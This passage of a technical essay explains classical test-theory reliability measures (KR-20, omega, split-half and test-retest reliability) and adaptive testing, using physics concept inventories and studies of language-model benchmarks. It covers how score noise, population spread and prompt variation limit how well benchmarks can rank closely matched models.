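|---|---|---|---|
| All five questions, faulty key | 1.08 | 1.14 | 0.06 |
| Question 5 removed | 0.83 | 2.22 | 0.83 |
| All five questions, corrected key | 1.08 | 3.81 | 0.89 |

With the faulty key, question 5 cancels nearly all the agreement among the other four. Reversing the key leaves the sum of the questions' separate variances unchanged but more than triples the variance of the total scores.

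For right-or-wrong questions, KR-20 equals Cronbach's alpha, which also works for questions with partial credit. *Integrated Framework for LLM Evaluation with Answer Generation* (2025) notes that Cronbach proved alpha is the average of all possible split-half estimates. This holds exactly if each estimate is four times the covariance of the two halves divided by the variance of the total. With this formula, the three ways of splitting the four sound questions give 0.90, 0.75 and 0.85, which average 0.83.

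In the invented class, KR-20 for the four sound questions is only 0.83, even though they put the examinees in an unusually clear order. KR-20 reaches 1 only if every examinee gets either everything right or everything wrong, and a test like that can't rank anyone within the two groups. A useful range of difficulties therefore lowers the coefficient slightly.

Alpha also assumes that every question reflects the underlying ability equally strongly. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), which validates a new physics survey, considers this assumption often unreasonable and reports a second coefficient, McDonald's omega, beside alpha. Omega starts from a model with one common factor, in which each question has a loading λ (how strongly it reflects the factor) and a leftover variance *u*. The formula, which *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) explains for machine-learning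 researchers, is

ω = (Σλ)² / ((Σλ)² + Σ*u*).

Neither coefficient proves that a test has only one factor. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) treated a high alpha as necessary but not sufficient, and accepted a personality scale only if alpha, omega and a third coefficient all reached 0.70.

### Comparing classes and comparing individuals

Physics education researchers usually ask for a reliability of at least 0.7 when a test compares groups and at least 0.8 when it assesses individuals. *Evaluating the Force Concept Inventory for different student groups* used these minimums in 2015, and *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* still uses them. Aslanides and Savage reported a KR-20 of 0.74 for the Relativity Concept Inventory, which is high enough to compare groups but not to assess individuals. The Force Concept Inventory met both minimums at the Norwegian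 university, where KR-20 was between 0.84 and 0.90 in three groups of students before and after their courses.

A test needs less reliability to measure groups than individuals because averaging scores reduces measurement error. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points and a reliability of 0.7, the standard error of measurement for one student's score is 10 × √0.3, or 5.5 points. In the average of a class of 30 students, this error shrinks by a factor of √30, to 1 point.

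A model on a leaderboard is a single examinee, so the higher minimum applies. Running the model many times on the same questions would average out the variation between runs, but not the luck of which questions the benchmark contains.

Even a reliability of 0.8 is a modest standard for a ranking. Suppose true scores and errors both follow a normal distribution and you pick two examinees at random. The test puts them in the right order 82% of the time if its reliability is 0.7, 85% if it is 0.8 and 90% if it is 0.9. A leaderboard with 20 models contains 190 pairs, so at a reliability of 0.8 about 28 pairs would be in the wrong order.

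### Who takes the test

Lewis's warning that reliability depends on the population matters far more for AI models than for students. It follows from the definition of reliability, which can also be written as

reliability = 1 − error variance / observed variance.

If a benchmark has a standard error of measurement of 2 points, and the scores of all the models on a leaderboard have a standard deviation of 12 points, its reliability is 1 − 4/144, or 0.97. Among the leading models alone, the standard deviation might be only 2.5 points, which lowers reliability to 1 − 4/6.25, or 0.36.

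The questions are the same, but the true scores of the leading models have a standard deviation of only √(6.25 − 4), or 1.5 points, which is less than the error. Under the same normal distributions as before, the benchmark correctly orders a random pair from the whole leaderboard 95% of the time and a random pair of leading models 70% of the time.

The leading models are this close. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, collected published scores up to March 2026. The five best coding models were within 1.3 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and within 9.1 points on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 multiple-choice questions. If those questions are a random sample of similar ones, a model that answers 90% of them correctly has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 198), or 2.1 points. Five models spaced evenly over 9.1 points have a standard deviation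 of 3.2, which would make the reliability about 0.56. This rough figure is probably somewhat too low, since an unusually hard sample of questions would lower every model's score and leave part of the ranking intact, but it is still far below 0.8.

Reliability shows the same dependence on who takes the test in physics. *Development and Validation of a conceptual survey instrument* (2021) reports KR-20 for one thermodynamics test taken by four groups of students: 0.61 in algebra-based introductory courses, 0.77 in calculus-based introductory courses, 0.79 among advanced undergraduates and 0.87 among graduate students. The paper attributes the higher values to less guessing. A single reliability figure for this test would be wrong for most of the people who take it.

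A simulation in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) isolates the effect of spread among examinees. A language model grades short answers against checklists of ten elements, so the answers serve as examinees and the elements as questions. With the model's error rate fixed at 4.72%, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. When the error rate doubled from 10% to 20% but the answers also became more varied, KR-20 barely changed, from 0.45 to 0.46. A low coefficient by itself therefore doesn't show whether the measurement is poor or the examinees are alike.

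A test can also have a high coefficient when it separates high scorers poorly. After their course, the Norwegian physics students averaged 86% and half of the questions discriminated poorly among them, but KR-20 was still 0.87. It stayed high because the few weaker students were easy to tell apart from everyone else. *Evaluating the Force Concept Inventory for different student groups* concluded that the test was unsuitable for the full group despite the coefficient.

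### High coefficients from mixed samples

Very short versions of AI benchmarks can be highly reliable. In *Psychometrically derived 60-question benchmarks*, Gignac and Ilić (2025) noted that human intelligence tests usually have only 15 to 60 questions. They used the results of 591 models to shorten three benchmarks: HellaSwag (10,042 questions in full), GSM8K, and WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. A summary with the same title on RiotIQ, an intelligence-testing site, lists the short versions at 58 to 60 questions, with reliabilities of 0.959 to 0.989. Omega was 0.96 for WinoGrande and 0.99 for the other two.

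The reliability coefficients of these tests comfortably exceed the customary minimums for assessing individuals, but they describe a broad sample. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023), an earlier study that also used 591 models, explains how they were chosen. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish a model. They removed near-duplicates by comparing results, then removed models with similar names and the same number of parameters. This kind of sample suits a study of how ability varies across models in general, but it contains few of the close comparisons that interest leaderboard readers.

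Reliability is lower among models with similar scores, and the standard error of measurement can be used to estimate how much lower. A reliability of 0.99 means that this error is a tenth of the sample's standard deviation. In a subgroup whose standard deviation is a fifth of the whole sample's, reliability would be 1 − 0.01/0.04, or 0.75, if the error stays the same. For the WinoGrande version, with a reliability of 0.96, the error is a fifth of the sample's standard deviation, so reliability in the subgroup would be zero, and the differences between scores would be no larger than noise alone produces. Neither the error nor the true differences will be exactly the same in the subgroup, because scores near the maximum have less room to vary.

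The short versions correlated with the full benchmarks at about 0.90, but two tests of the same ability, each with a reliability of at least 0.96, should correlate at 0.96 or more. The shortfall suggests that the selected questions measure something slightly different from the full set. It may also just reflect a curved relationship, for example because scores on the short version reach their maximum sooner.

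To check their method for fitting response curves, Zhou and colleagues split a set of held-out answers into two parts, estimated each model's ability separately from each part, and compared the two rankings. The rankings were identical (Kendall's tau = 1.0).

There were only 12 models, however. Eight were strong, and Zhou and colleagues added four weak ones so that the questions would have something to separate. Of the 66 possible pairs of models, 32 consist of a strong model and a weak one, and almost any large set of questions would order those correctly. The 20 other methods and settings that they tried produced tau values between 0.88 and 1.0. Each swapped pair lowers tau by 0.03, so even the worst of them disagreed on only four pairs. Three of the older methods also reached 1.0 in one of their settings. Because nearly every method achieved high agreement, that agreement is weak evidence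 for any one of them, and it doesn't show that the benchmarks can separate leading models.

When Zhou and colleagues compared rankings with human preferences, they also computed the variance of the scores with and without the weak models. Removing the weak models reduced the variance from 0.0434 to 0.0010, and so the standard deviation from about 21 points to about 3. At those variances, a benchmark with a standard error of 2 points would have a reliability of 0.99 in the mixed group and 0.60 among the strong models.

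### Short tests and adaptive tests

Running a large benchmark on a large model is expensive, so there is a practical reason to look for short versions. Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024), in *metabench*, reduced six benchmarks with 28,632 questions to 858 questions in total. They used the results of more than 5,000 models and proceeded as follows:

1. They removed questions that more than 95% of the models answered correctly, questions with almost no variation and questions whose correlation with the total score was about zero.
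2. They drew many random subsets of each benchmark and kept the 350 questions that best predicted the full score.
3. They fitted response curves to those questions and kept the ones with the most information across the whole range of ability.

The typical error in predicting a model's full score on one benchmark was 1.24 points. Kipnis and colleagues also made a second version with entirely different questions, for people who want to test a model repeatedly. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* similarly reports that 1% to 3% of the questions were enough to predict scores on safety benchmarks.

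An adaptive test goes further and chooses different questions for each examinee. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, took this idea from computerised school examinations. They first fitted a curve with a difficulty *b* and a slope *a* to every question, using the results of 102 models. The test itself is a loop:

1. Put a question to the model.
2. Estimate the model's ability from all its answers so far.
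3. Choose the unused question with the most Fisher information at that ability, and repeat.

With these curves, the information in a question is *a*² × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of a right answer. It is greatest when *p* is one half, so the test gives a model a harder question after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer. The test can stop after a fixed number of questions or when the estimate is precise enough. Hofmann and colleagues tried stopping once the standard error was smaller than the average gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. On HellaSwag, this took about 20 questions for a model at the start of its training and more than 80 for the same model midway through.

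They tested the method on versions of six models saved at different stages of training. On MMLU it gave steadier results than a random sample of questions and better predicted a model's rank on a related benchmark, with a fiftieth of the questions. The advantage was largest for very short tests. Averaged over all six benchmarks, ten adaptively chosen questions predicted a model's rank on the related benchmark to within 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for ten random ones. With 500 questions, the figures were 8.3 and 9.1. The method also avoids most faulty questions, because they tend to have flat curves and so give little information. A test of 100 questions from MMLU contained 0.01 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.75 in a random sample.

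These gains depend on assumptions that an ordinary average doesn't need. Like the search for faulty questions by Truong and colleagues, the method assumes that the questions measure a single ability and that equally able models' answers to different questions are unrelated. The curves also have to be accurate. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) checked this by splitting the examinees instead of the questions. It randomly divided 102 models into two groups of 51 and fitted curves to each group for a set of mathematics problems in 11 languages. The slopes from the two groups correlated at 0.61 on average, ranging from 0.42 to 0.75, which the paper calls strong agreement. Applying the Spearman-Brown formula to the average suggests a reliability of about 0.76 for slopes estimated from all 102 models. That is adequate for choosing generally informative questions, though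 many individual slopes will be quite inaccurate.

The assumption that causes the most trouble is that a new model behaves like the models used to fit the curves. Hofmann and colleagues point out that every question none of those models answered correctly receives the same maximum difficulty. A stronger model will quickly reach these questions, but the test does not rank them by difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the curves regularly.

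Several studies have tested how well short tests work on models stronger than those used to build them. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) built short versions of benchmarks from weaker models' results and applied them to the top 30% of models. Nearly all of the elaborate methods did worse than averaging over a random sample of questions, and one did about as well. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from a few known ones. Its predictions for the newest models were better when the older models in the data were more recent.

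*Zipbench* (2026) is more encouraging. Its short tests, built using results from the lower-scoring 75% of models, predicted the stronger models' scores with an average error of 3.2 points, only slightly more than in the easier direction. An older method had an error of 3.9 points in the same trial. The short tests are accurate enough to show roughly how capable a new model is, but they can't rank the strong models in the study by Zhou and colleagues, whose scores span only about 3.2 points.

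In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) looked for the smallest difference between two models at which a short test and the full benchmark agree on the better one at least 80% of the time. With ten questions, no method of selecting them reached 80% agreement for models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. For models 2 points apart, ten questions gave the same order as the full benchmark at most 65% of the time, while 500 questions did so more than 90% of the time with several methods. At 500 questions, a random sample was about as good as a carefully selected one. Among models of the same size, 51% of pairs were too close for a 25-question test to order reliably.

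### Do thousands of questions settle the matter?

Random error is mostly a problem for short tests, and length largely protects a benchmark with thousands of questions from it. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a test's reliability from its length and the average correlation between pairs of questions. The table uses invented correlations of 0.05 for a mixed group of models and 0.002 for a group of similar ones.

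| Number of questions | Reliability, mixed group | Reliability, similar models |
|---|---|---|
| 30, as in the Force Concept Inventory | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 198, as in GPQA Diamond | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| 14,042, as in MMLU | 1.00 | 0.97 |

With 14,042 questions, even a tiny correlation between questions is enough to produce high split-half reliability. Adding questions isn't a practical solution for benchmarks like GPQA Diamond, which are short because writing hard questions is slow and expensive. It also leaves two other problems unsolved.

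Split-half reliability does not detect bias that affects both halves equally. Suppose a harness misreads the way a particular model writes its answers, and marks 5% of its correct answers as wrong throughout the benchmark. The model loses about the same number of points on both halves, so the halves agree. Adding questions only makes the loss more consistent. KR-20 counts any consistent difference between examinees as a difference in true score, whatever causes it. If true ability and bias are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 3 points across a group of models, then KR-20 approaches 1 as the benchmark grows, even though bias accounts for half of the variance in scores.

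Zhu observed a mild form of this. The KR-20 was 0.52, but it would have averaged 0.47 if the grading model's errors had been random, at the same rates. It was higher because the model's errors clustered, and repeated errors look like consistency. Repeated questions have the same effect. If a benchmark contained every question twice, with one copy in each half, models that always answered the same question the same way would get identical scores on both halves. The halves would correlate perfectly, but the benchmark would have only half as many different questions as it seemed to.

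The other problem is the shortage of hard questions described in the previous section. If a question has a slope of 2 and its difficulty equals a model's ability, the model has an even chance of answering correctly, and the Fisher information is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1. If the question is three units too easy, the model answers correctly 99.75% of the time, and the information is about 0.01. Ten thousand questions that easy provide about as much information about the model's ability as a hundred well-chosen ones. A high split-half correlation also doesn't rule out faulty questions, because a tendency to agree with wrong keys can be as consistent across the two halves as knowledge is.

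A laboratory that wants to know whether a benchmark can rank its closest competitors should therefore compute KR-20 from those competitors' answers alone. With five or six models the estimate will be very uncertain, and if they all have the same score it can't be computed, because the formula divides by the variance of the scores, which is zero. In that case the standard error of measurement is more useful than the coefficient, since it is in points and the laboratory can compare it directly with the gap between two models.

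## What happens when the same question is asked twice?

The two halves of a test come from a single sitting, so comparing them can't show whether an examinee would give the same answers on another day. To find out, test developers give the same people the same test again. Test-retest reliability is the agreement between the two sets of scores, usually expressed as a correlation across examinees. The interval between sittings should be long enough for people to forget their answers and short enough for their knowledge to stay the same.

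### One hundred students, two sittings

In *The puzzling reliability of the Force Concept Inventory*, Lasry, Rosenfield and colleagues (2011) retested students at John Abbott College, a two-year college in Montreal. Over three years, 111 students took the Force Concept Inventory (FCI) in the first week of a course on electricity and magnetism, not knowing they would see it again. Within a week Lasry, who taught all three classes, offered bonus points for retaking it, and 100 students did. They had no teaching or review of mechanics between the two tests.

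Total scores were very stable across the two sittings. The average rose from 46.9% to 48.5%, and the totals correlated at 0.89. KR-20, a measure of internal consistency, was 0.900 in the first sitting and 0.812 in the second. All three coefficients exceed 0.8, the usual minimum for assessing individuals.

The answers were much less stable. The average student changed 9.4 of the 30 answers, or 31%. The last column of this table follows from the probabilities and the first average score:

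| First answer | Second answer | Probability, given the first answer | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.82 | 38% |
| Right | Wrong | 0.18 | 8% |
| Wrong | Right | 0.19 | 10% |
| Wrong | Same wrong option | 0.57 | 30% |
| Wrong | Different wrong option | 0.24 | 13% |

### Why the totals barely moved

A switch from one wrong option to another leaves the score alone, so only the second and third rows matter. The class started with 46.9% of its answers right and 53.1% wrong:

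change in average score = 0.19 × 53.1 − 0.18 × 46.9 = 10.1 − 8.4 ≈ 1.6 points.

Gains and losses nearly cancelled because a wrong answer was about as likely to become right as a right answer was to become wrong, and the class started with about as many wrong answers as right ones. With the same probabilities, a class that started at 80% correct would gain 3.8 percentage points and lose 14.4.

A real class would be unlikely to drop 11 points in a week. Its students would presumably keep more of their right answers, so the probabilities would be different. When an average stays the same, gains must equal losses, and if that average is 50%, the two probabilities must also be equal. Their similarity therefore mostly reflects the stable average rather than explaining it.

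The correlation was high because students' totals changed much less than they differed from one another. A stable class average alone would not ensure this, since some students' gains can offset others' losses. About 18.5% of a student's answers, or 5.6 of the 30, switched between right and wrong. If each switch were independently as likely to be a gain as a loss, a student's total would typically change by √5.6, or 2.4 questions, which is 7.9 points. The actual standard deviation of the changes was 8.5 points, close to what random switching would produce. The totals themselves had a standard deviation of about 18 points, if the spread was similar in both sittings, so the order of the class changed little.

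The variation between sittings still matters for an individual. If the difference between two sittings has a standard deviation of 8.5 points, each score has a standard error of measurement of 8.5/√2, or 6 points, which is almost two questions.

### Stable probabilities, changing answers

Lasry and colleagues explain the result with the resources model, a theory in physics education that says students have many loosely connected ideas about force, some of which are activated by the context of a question. The same question should activate similar ideas each time, so a student's probability of choosing each option stays the same, though the student's choice may change. These fluctuations average out in a total over 30 questions.

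The data fit this theory, but also a simpler one in which students know some answers and guess among the options they can't rule out. Students kept 82% of their right answers but repeated the same wrong option only 57% of the time. Students guessing blindly among five options would repeat it 20% of the time, and students with a firm misconception would repeat it nearly always. Lasry and colleagues' probability model of the changes matched the data almost perfectly, but a model with three adjustable probabilities would fit almost any three independent shares.

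The students were a small group of volunteers from one teacher's classes at one college, and they averaged below 50%. Lasry and colleagues call for replication in other populations. Some students may have remembered their answers from a few days earlier, which would make the test look more stable than it is.

An earlier retest suggests that students outside Montreal also change their answers. Davenport (2008), in *The Reliability of the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation*, gave students a similar physics test twice, four weeks apart, with no formal physics teaching in between. Group statistics were very stable, but introductory students answered only about 60% of the questions the same way. Students who had finished their instruction scored higher but were no more consistent.

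### Repeating a test on a model

A language model has no memory of an earlier call unless the harness includes the earlier text in the new one, and it doesn't tire or get bored. People cannot completely forget their previous thoughts, as Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, but a model can produce independent answers to the same question. With a model, a laboratory can therefore run the series of repetitions that is only hypothetical in classical test theory.

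In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), each of 25 models answered 300 questions about its own behaviour 30 times, each time in a new conversation. The scores were very stable, with correlations of at least 0.965 across runs. The questionnaire had no right answers, so this result is not evidence of how stable scores on a test of ability would be.

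A model's answers vary because the software usually picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. The software divides the model's raw value for each token by the temperature before converting the values into probabilities, so a lower temperature makes the leading option more likely. With raw values of 2, 1, 0 and 0 for options A to D, the model picks A 61% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 85% of the time at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of picking A approaches 100%.

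The closest equivalent of the Montreal experiment is Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*. They ran models ten times on MMLU-Redux, a re-checked selection of MMLU questions, and called a question consistent if the model chose the same option at least nine times. These are the results for a small model (8 billion parameters) and a medium-sized one (70 billion):

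| Model | Temperature | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between runs | Consistent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.3 | 64.5% | 0.2 points | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.0 | 61.6% | 0.3 points | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 80.5% | 0.1 points | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 80.5% | 0.1 points | 94% |

At a temperature of 1, the small model gave inconsistent answers to half of the questions, yet its accuracy barely changed. The larger model was far more consistent, but at a temperature of 0.3 it consistently chose a wrong option on 18% of the questions.

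More recent models also give fairly stable answers, though the interface matters. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* reports that a GPT-5.3 model's test-retest agreement on MMLU was 99.1% through the API and 90.9% through the chatbot.

### Variation at temperature zero

Repeated runs can differ even at temperature zero, when the software always takes the most probable token. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, trace this to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order in which its terms are added.

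The sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 depends on the order of addition in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format in which the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

The order of such additions can change with the type and number of chips and with the batch size, which is how many requests the computer processes together. The effect on a probability is usually tiny, but it can change which token ranks first when two are almost tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another run, and the two texts diverged from that point.

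Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of chip type, chip number and batch size. One model that writes out long reasoning had a standard deviation in accuracy of 9.15 points on a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, which is less than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, its accuracy varied by about 1 point. The variation on the competition problems disappeared with 32-bit arithmetic. None of these tests was multiple choice, and a model that answers with a single letter has far fewer chances to diverge between runs.

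A model's output can depend on the batch even on one machine. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a model answered one fixed prompt at temperature zero in five different batches. Four of the outputs matched, and the other diverged at token 58. One prompt can't show how often this happens, but in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), repeated runs without random sampling differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases. Rounding mostly affects tokens the model is uncertain about. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it significantly changed probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but had a negligible effect on those near 0 or 1.

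### Repeating a question and rewording it

Psychometricians distinguish test-retest reliability from parallel-forms reliability, the agreement between different versions of a test meant to measure the same thing. Lasry and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.78 between the Force Concept Inventory and the test that Davenport used. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) applies the same distinction to models. Rerunning an identical prompt measures test-retest reliability, and changing irrelevant details of the prompt measures parallel-forms reliability.

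Rewording a question usually changes more answers than repeating it does. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, two answers from one 8-billion-parameter model to a question from TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods, differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. Rewording had the larger effect in 11 of the paper's 12 combinations of model and benchmark. As with repetition, overall accuracy often changes little even when many individual answers change. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on four benchmarks and found that paraphrasing usually changed accuracy only modestly, but in the most extreme case more than 23% of questions switched between right and wrong.

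In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) kept each question's wording and put irrelevant text in front of it. They generated ten texts of about 10,000 tokens each from made-up words, such as random five-letter strings. Eight models answered up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks, 20 times without the added text and twice with each of the ten texts. Two of the benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, were multiple choice.

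Zhang and colleagues measured instability by taking the change in a model's success rate on each question, ignoring whether it was a gain or a loss, and averaging over all the questions. Even useless text would appear to have an effect on this measure, because 20 runs give only a rough success rate. A question that a model gets right half the time would seem to change by about 13 points on average through luck alone. They therefore estimated this noise from the runs without added text and subtracted it. The results for MMLU-Pro, in percentage points except for the first column, were as follows:

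| Model | Accuracy without added text | Change in accuracy | Instability | Average loss on the worst-affected tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4% | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
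| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-4.1 had exactly the same accuracy with and without the nonsense, although its success rate on individual questions changed by 4.3 points on average. The tenth of questions that improved most and the tenth that worsened most accounted for 88.3% of the total change. Overall accuracy sometimes changed too, as when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA Diamond.

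To check that these changes were more than luck, Zhang and colleagues measured split-half reliability by randomly dividing each question's runs into two halves, instead of dividing the questions as is usual. They calculated the change on every question from each half and correlated the two sets of changes. The average correlation across the eight models was 0.73 on MMLU-Pro, 0.62 on GPQA Diamond, 0.60 on SimpleQA (short factual questions) and 0.50 on Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields). Run-to-run noise alone would have given a correlation near zero. The Spearman-Brown correction, which accounts for using only half the runs, raises 0.73 to 0.84 and 0.50 to 0.67.

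Each model therefore has its own set of questions on which irrelevant text reliably helps or hurts. The sets have little in common, as the changes on MMLU-Pro had an average correlation of 0.00 across pairs of models. The sets also depend on the kind of text. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 other material, such as web pages and unrelated questions, the changes from different kinds of text correlated at only 0.37 on average.

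Most of the models answered without written reasoning, and the rest used as little as possible. Reasoning reduces the effect. When GPT-4.1 reasoned step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points. But repeating one fixed prompt cannot average out this kind of error, because it recurs every time, so a laboratory also has to vary the prompt.

### Getting it right every time

Some uses require a model to be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested for this consistency with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and 18 models answered each question six times. Most answers were free text rather than multiple choice.

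The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required four correct runs on each of a question's four variants, or 16 correct answers, the average for these models was 86%. They estimated this from the six runs. If a model answers a variant correctly in five of the six runs, for example, 5 of the 15 possible sets of four runs contain no mistake, so the variant scores one third. The score for a family is the product of its four variants' scores.

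This multiplication accounts for most of the fall to 86%. On a single question, the five models were right in all four runs 94% to 97.5% of the time, averaging 95.5%. At that average rate, a model would get four questions right in all four runs 83% of the time if failures were unrelated. The 86% therefore does not mean that models answered 14% of the questions inconsistently.

Across the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from consistent failures, meaning questions that a model missed in all six runs. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right at least once in four runs on 97.9% of questions and right all four times on 97.5%, so almost all of its mistakes were repeatable. The weakest, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, was much less consistent. It was right at least once on 83.6% of questions and all four times on 52.6%.

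The questions are also not typical of everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one model had failed during development. People were right 90.8% of the time, but they took only one version of each question, once, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

### What averaging removes

Suppose a model takes a benchmark of 198 multiple-choice questions, the length of GPQA Diamond. It always gets 138 of them right, always gets 20 wrong, and answers the other 40 correctly half the time. Its expected score is (138 + 40 × 0.5) / 198, or 79.8%.

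Only the 40 uncertain questions vary between runs. Each contributes a variance of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, to the number of right answers. If the answers are independent, the variances add up to 10, so the standard deviation is √10, or about 3.2 questions, which is 1.6 percentage points on a 198-question test. The difference between two runs of the same model has a standard deviation of 1.6 × √2, or about 2.3 points, so two laboratories could easily publish scores 2 points apart for the same model.

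Averaging several runs reduces this error, but not the error from having chosen these 198 questions. In another set of the same kind, the model might always fail 25 questions instead of 20, and it would do so in every run. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, puts the two errors in one formula:

variance of the score = (*V* + *W*/*R*) / *N*.

*N* is the number of questions and *R* the number of runs. *W* is the variance between repeated answers to one question, averaged over the questions. *V* is the variance between questions in the model's long-run success rate, which here is 1, 0.5 or 0. In the example, *W* is 0.051 and *V* is 0.111. The standard errors, in points, are:

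| Runs | From random answers | From the choice of questions | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Sixteen runs cost 16 times as much as one but reduce the combined error only from 2.9 to 2.4 points, because the larger error comes from the choice of questions, which stays the same in every run. Test-retest reliability misses this error because it also reuses the questions. If the questions happened to suit a student or model the first time, they give the same advantage the second time, and the correlation includes that luck in the true score.

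Miller warns against lowering the temperature to get rid of the variation. Suppose that at temperature zero the model always answers 20 of the uncertain questions correctly and the other 20 incorrectly. Its score is still 79.8% and no longer changes between runs, but the error from the choice of questions rises from 2.4 to 2.9 points. The total error is as large as before, and averaging over repeated runs can no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also change the expected score. A model that picks the right option with a probability of 0.6 on every question has an expected score of 60%, but it will score 100% at temperature zero.

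When a model answers without written reasoning, Miller recommends scoring each question by the probability the model assigns to the correct option. The 40 uncertain questions would then count as 0.5 each, and a single run would be enough to remove the random part of the error. For a model that reasons before answering, the laboratory has to repeat the test to reduce that error.

Zhou and Wen (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems with each of two prompts. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the margin of error in a model's score by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. Twelve of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard were too close to separate. Zhou and Wen still recommend two or three runs, because a single run can't show how much of the error is random.

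Repetition is more useful when comparing two similar models on the same questions. If both models tend to miss the same questions, an unusually hard set lowers both scores and leaves the difference between them about the same. The choice of questions then adds less noise to the comparison, and Wang found that most of the remaining noise typically came from random variation between runs. In Wang's example, two models each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. Comparing their separate scores from one run can detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging many runs lowers that threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

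## Would another laboratory get the same score?

A laboratory that repeats its own test usually keeps the same prompt, harness and computer, so an error in any of them recurs in every run and goes unnoticed. A second laboratory may change all three at once.

AI researchers can check a benchmark at a second laboratory in two ways. They can test the same model again and see whether its score recurs, or test new models and see whether the question statistics recur. Physicists usually have only the second option. They can rarely send a class to another university to be examined again, so they give the same questions to new students there. A benchmark can pass one check and fail the other. Two laboratories that install the same faulty harness will agree on every score, even if the questions work badly. If the questions are sound, both laboratories can rank the models correctly even though one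 scores every model three points lower.

### The same questions at other universities

The Norwegian results for the Force Concept Inventory (FCI) come from three introductory physics courses in autumn 2012, whose students took a Norwegian translation. *Evaluating the Force Concept Inventory for different student groups* reports these figures, with the value before the course first and the value after it second:

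| Students' subjects | Number of students | Average score | Mean discrimination index | Mean item-total correlation | KR-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 140 / 91 | 78% / 86% | 0.49 / 0.36 | 0.50 / 0.34 | 0.90 / 0.87 |
| Marine technology, industrial economics, mechanical engineering | 182 / 105 | 70% / 72% | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.45 / 0.48 | 0.87 / 0.88 |
| Electronics, cybernetics, nanotechnology | 91 / 58 | 72% / 81% | 0.45 / 0.42 | 0.42 / 0.49 | 0.84 / 0.86 |

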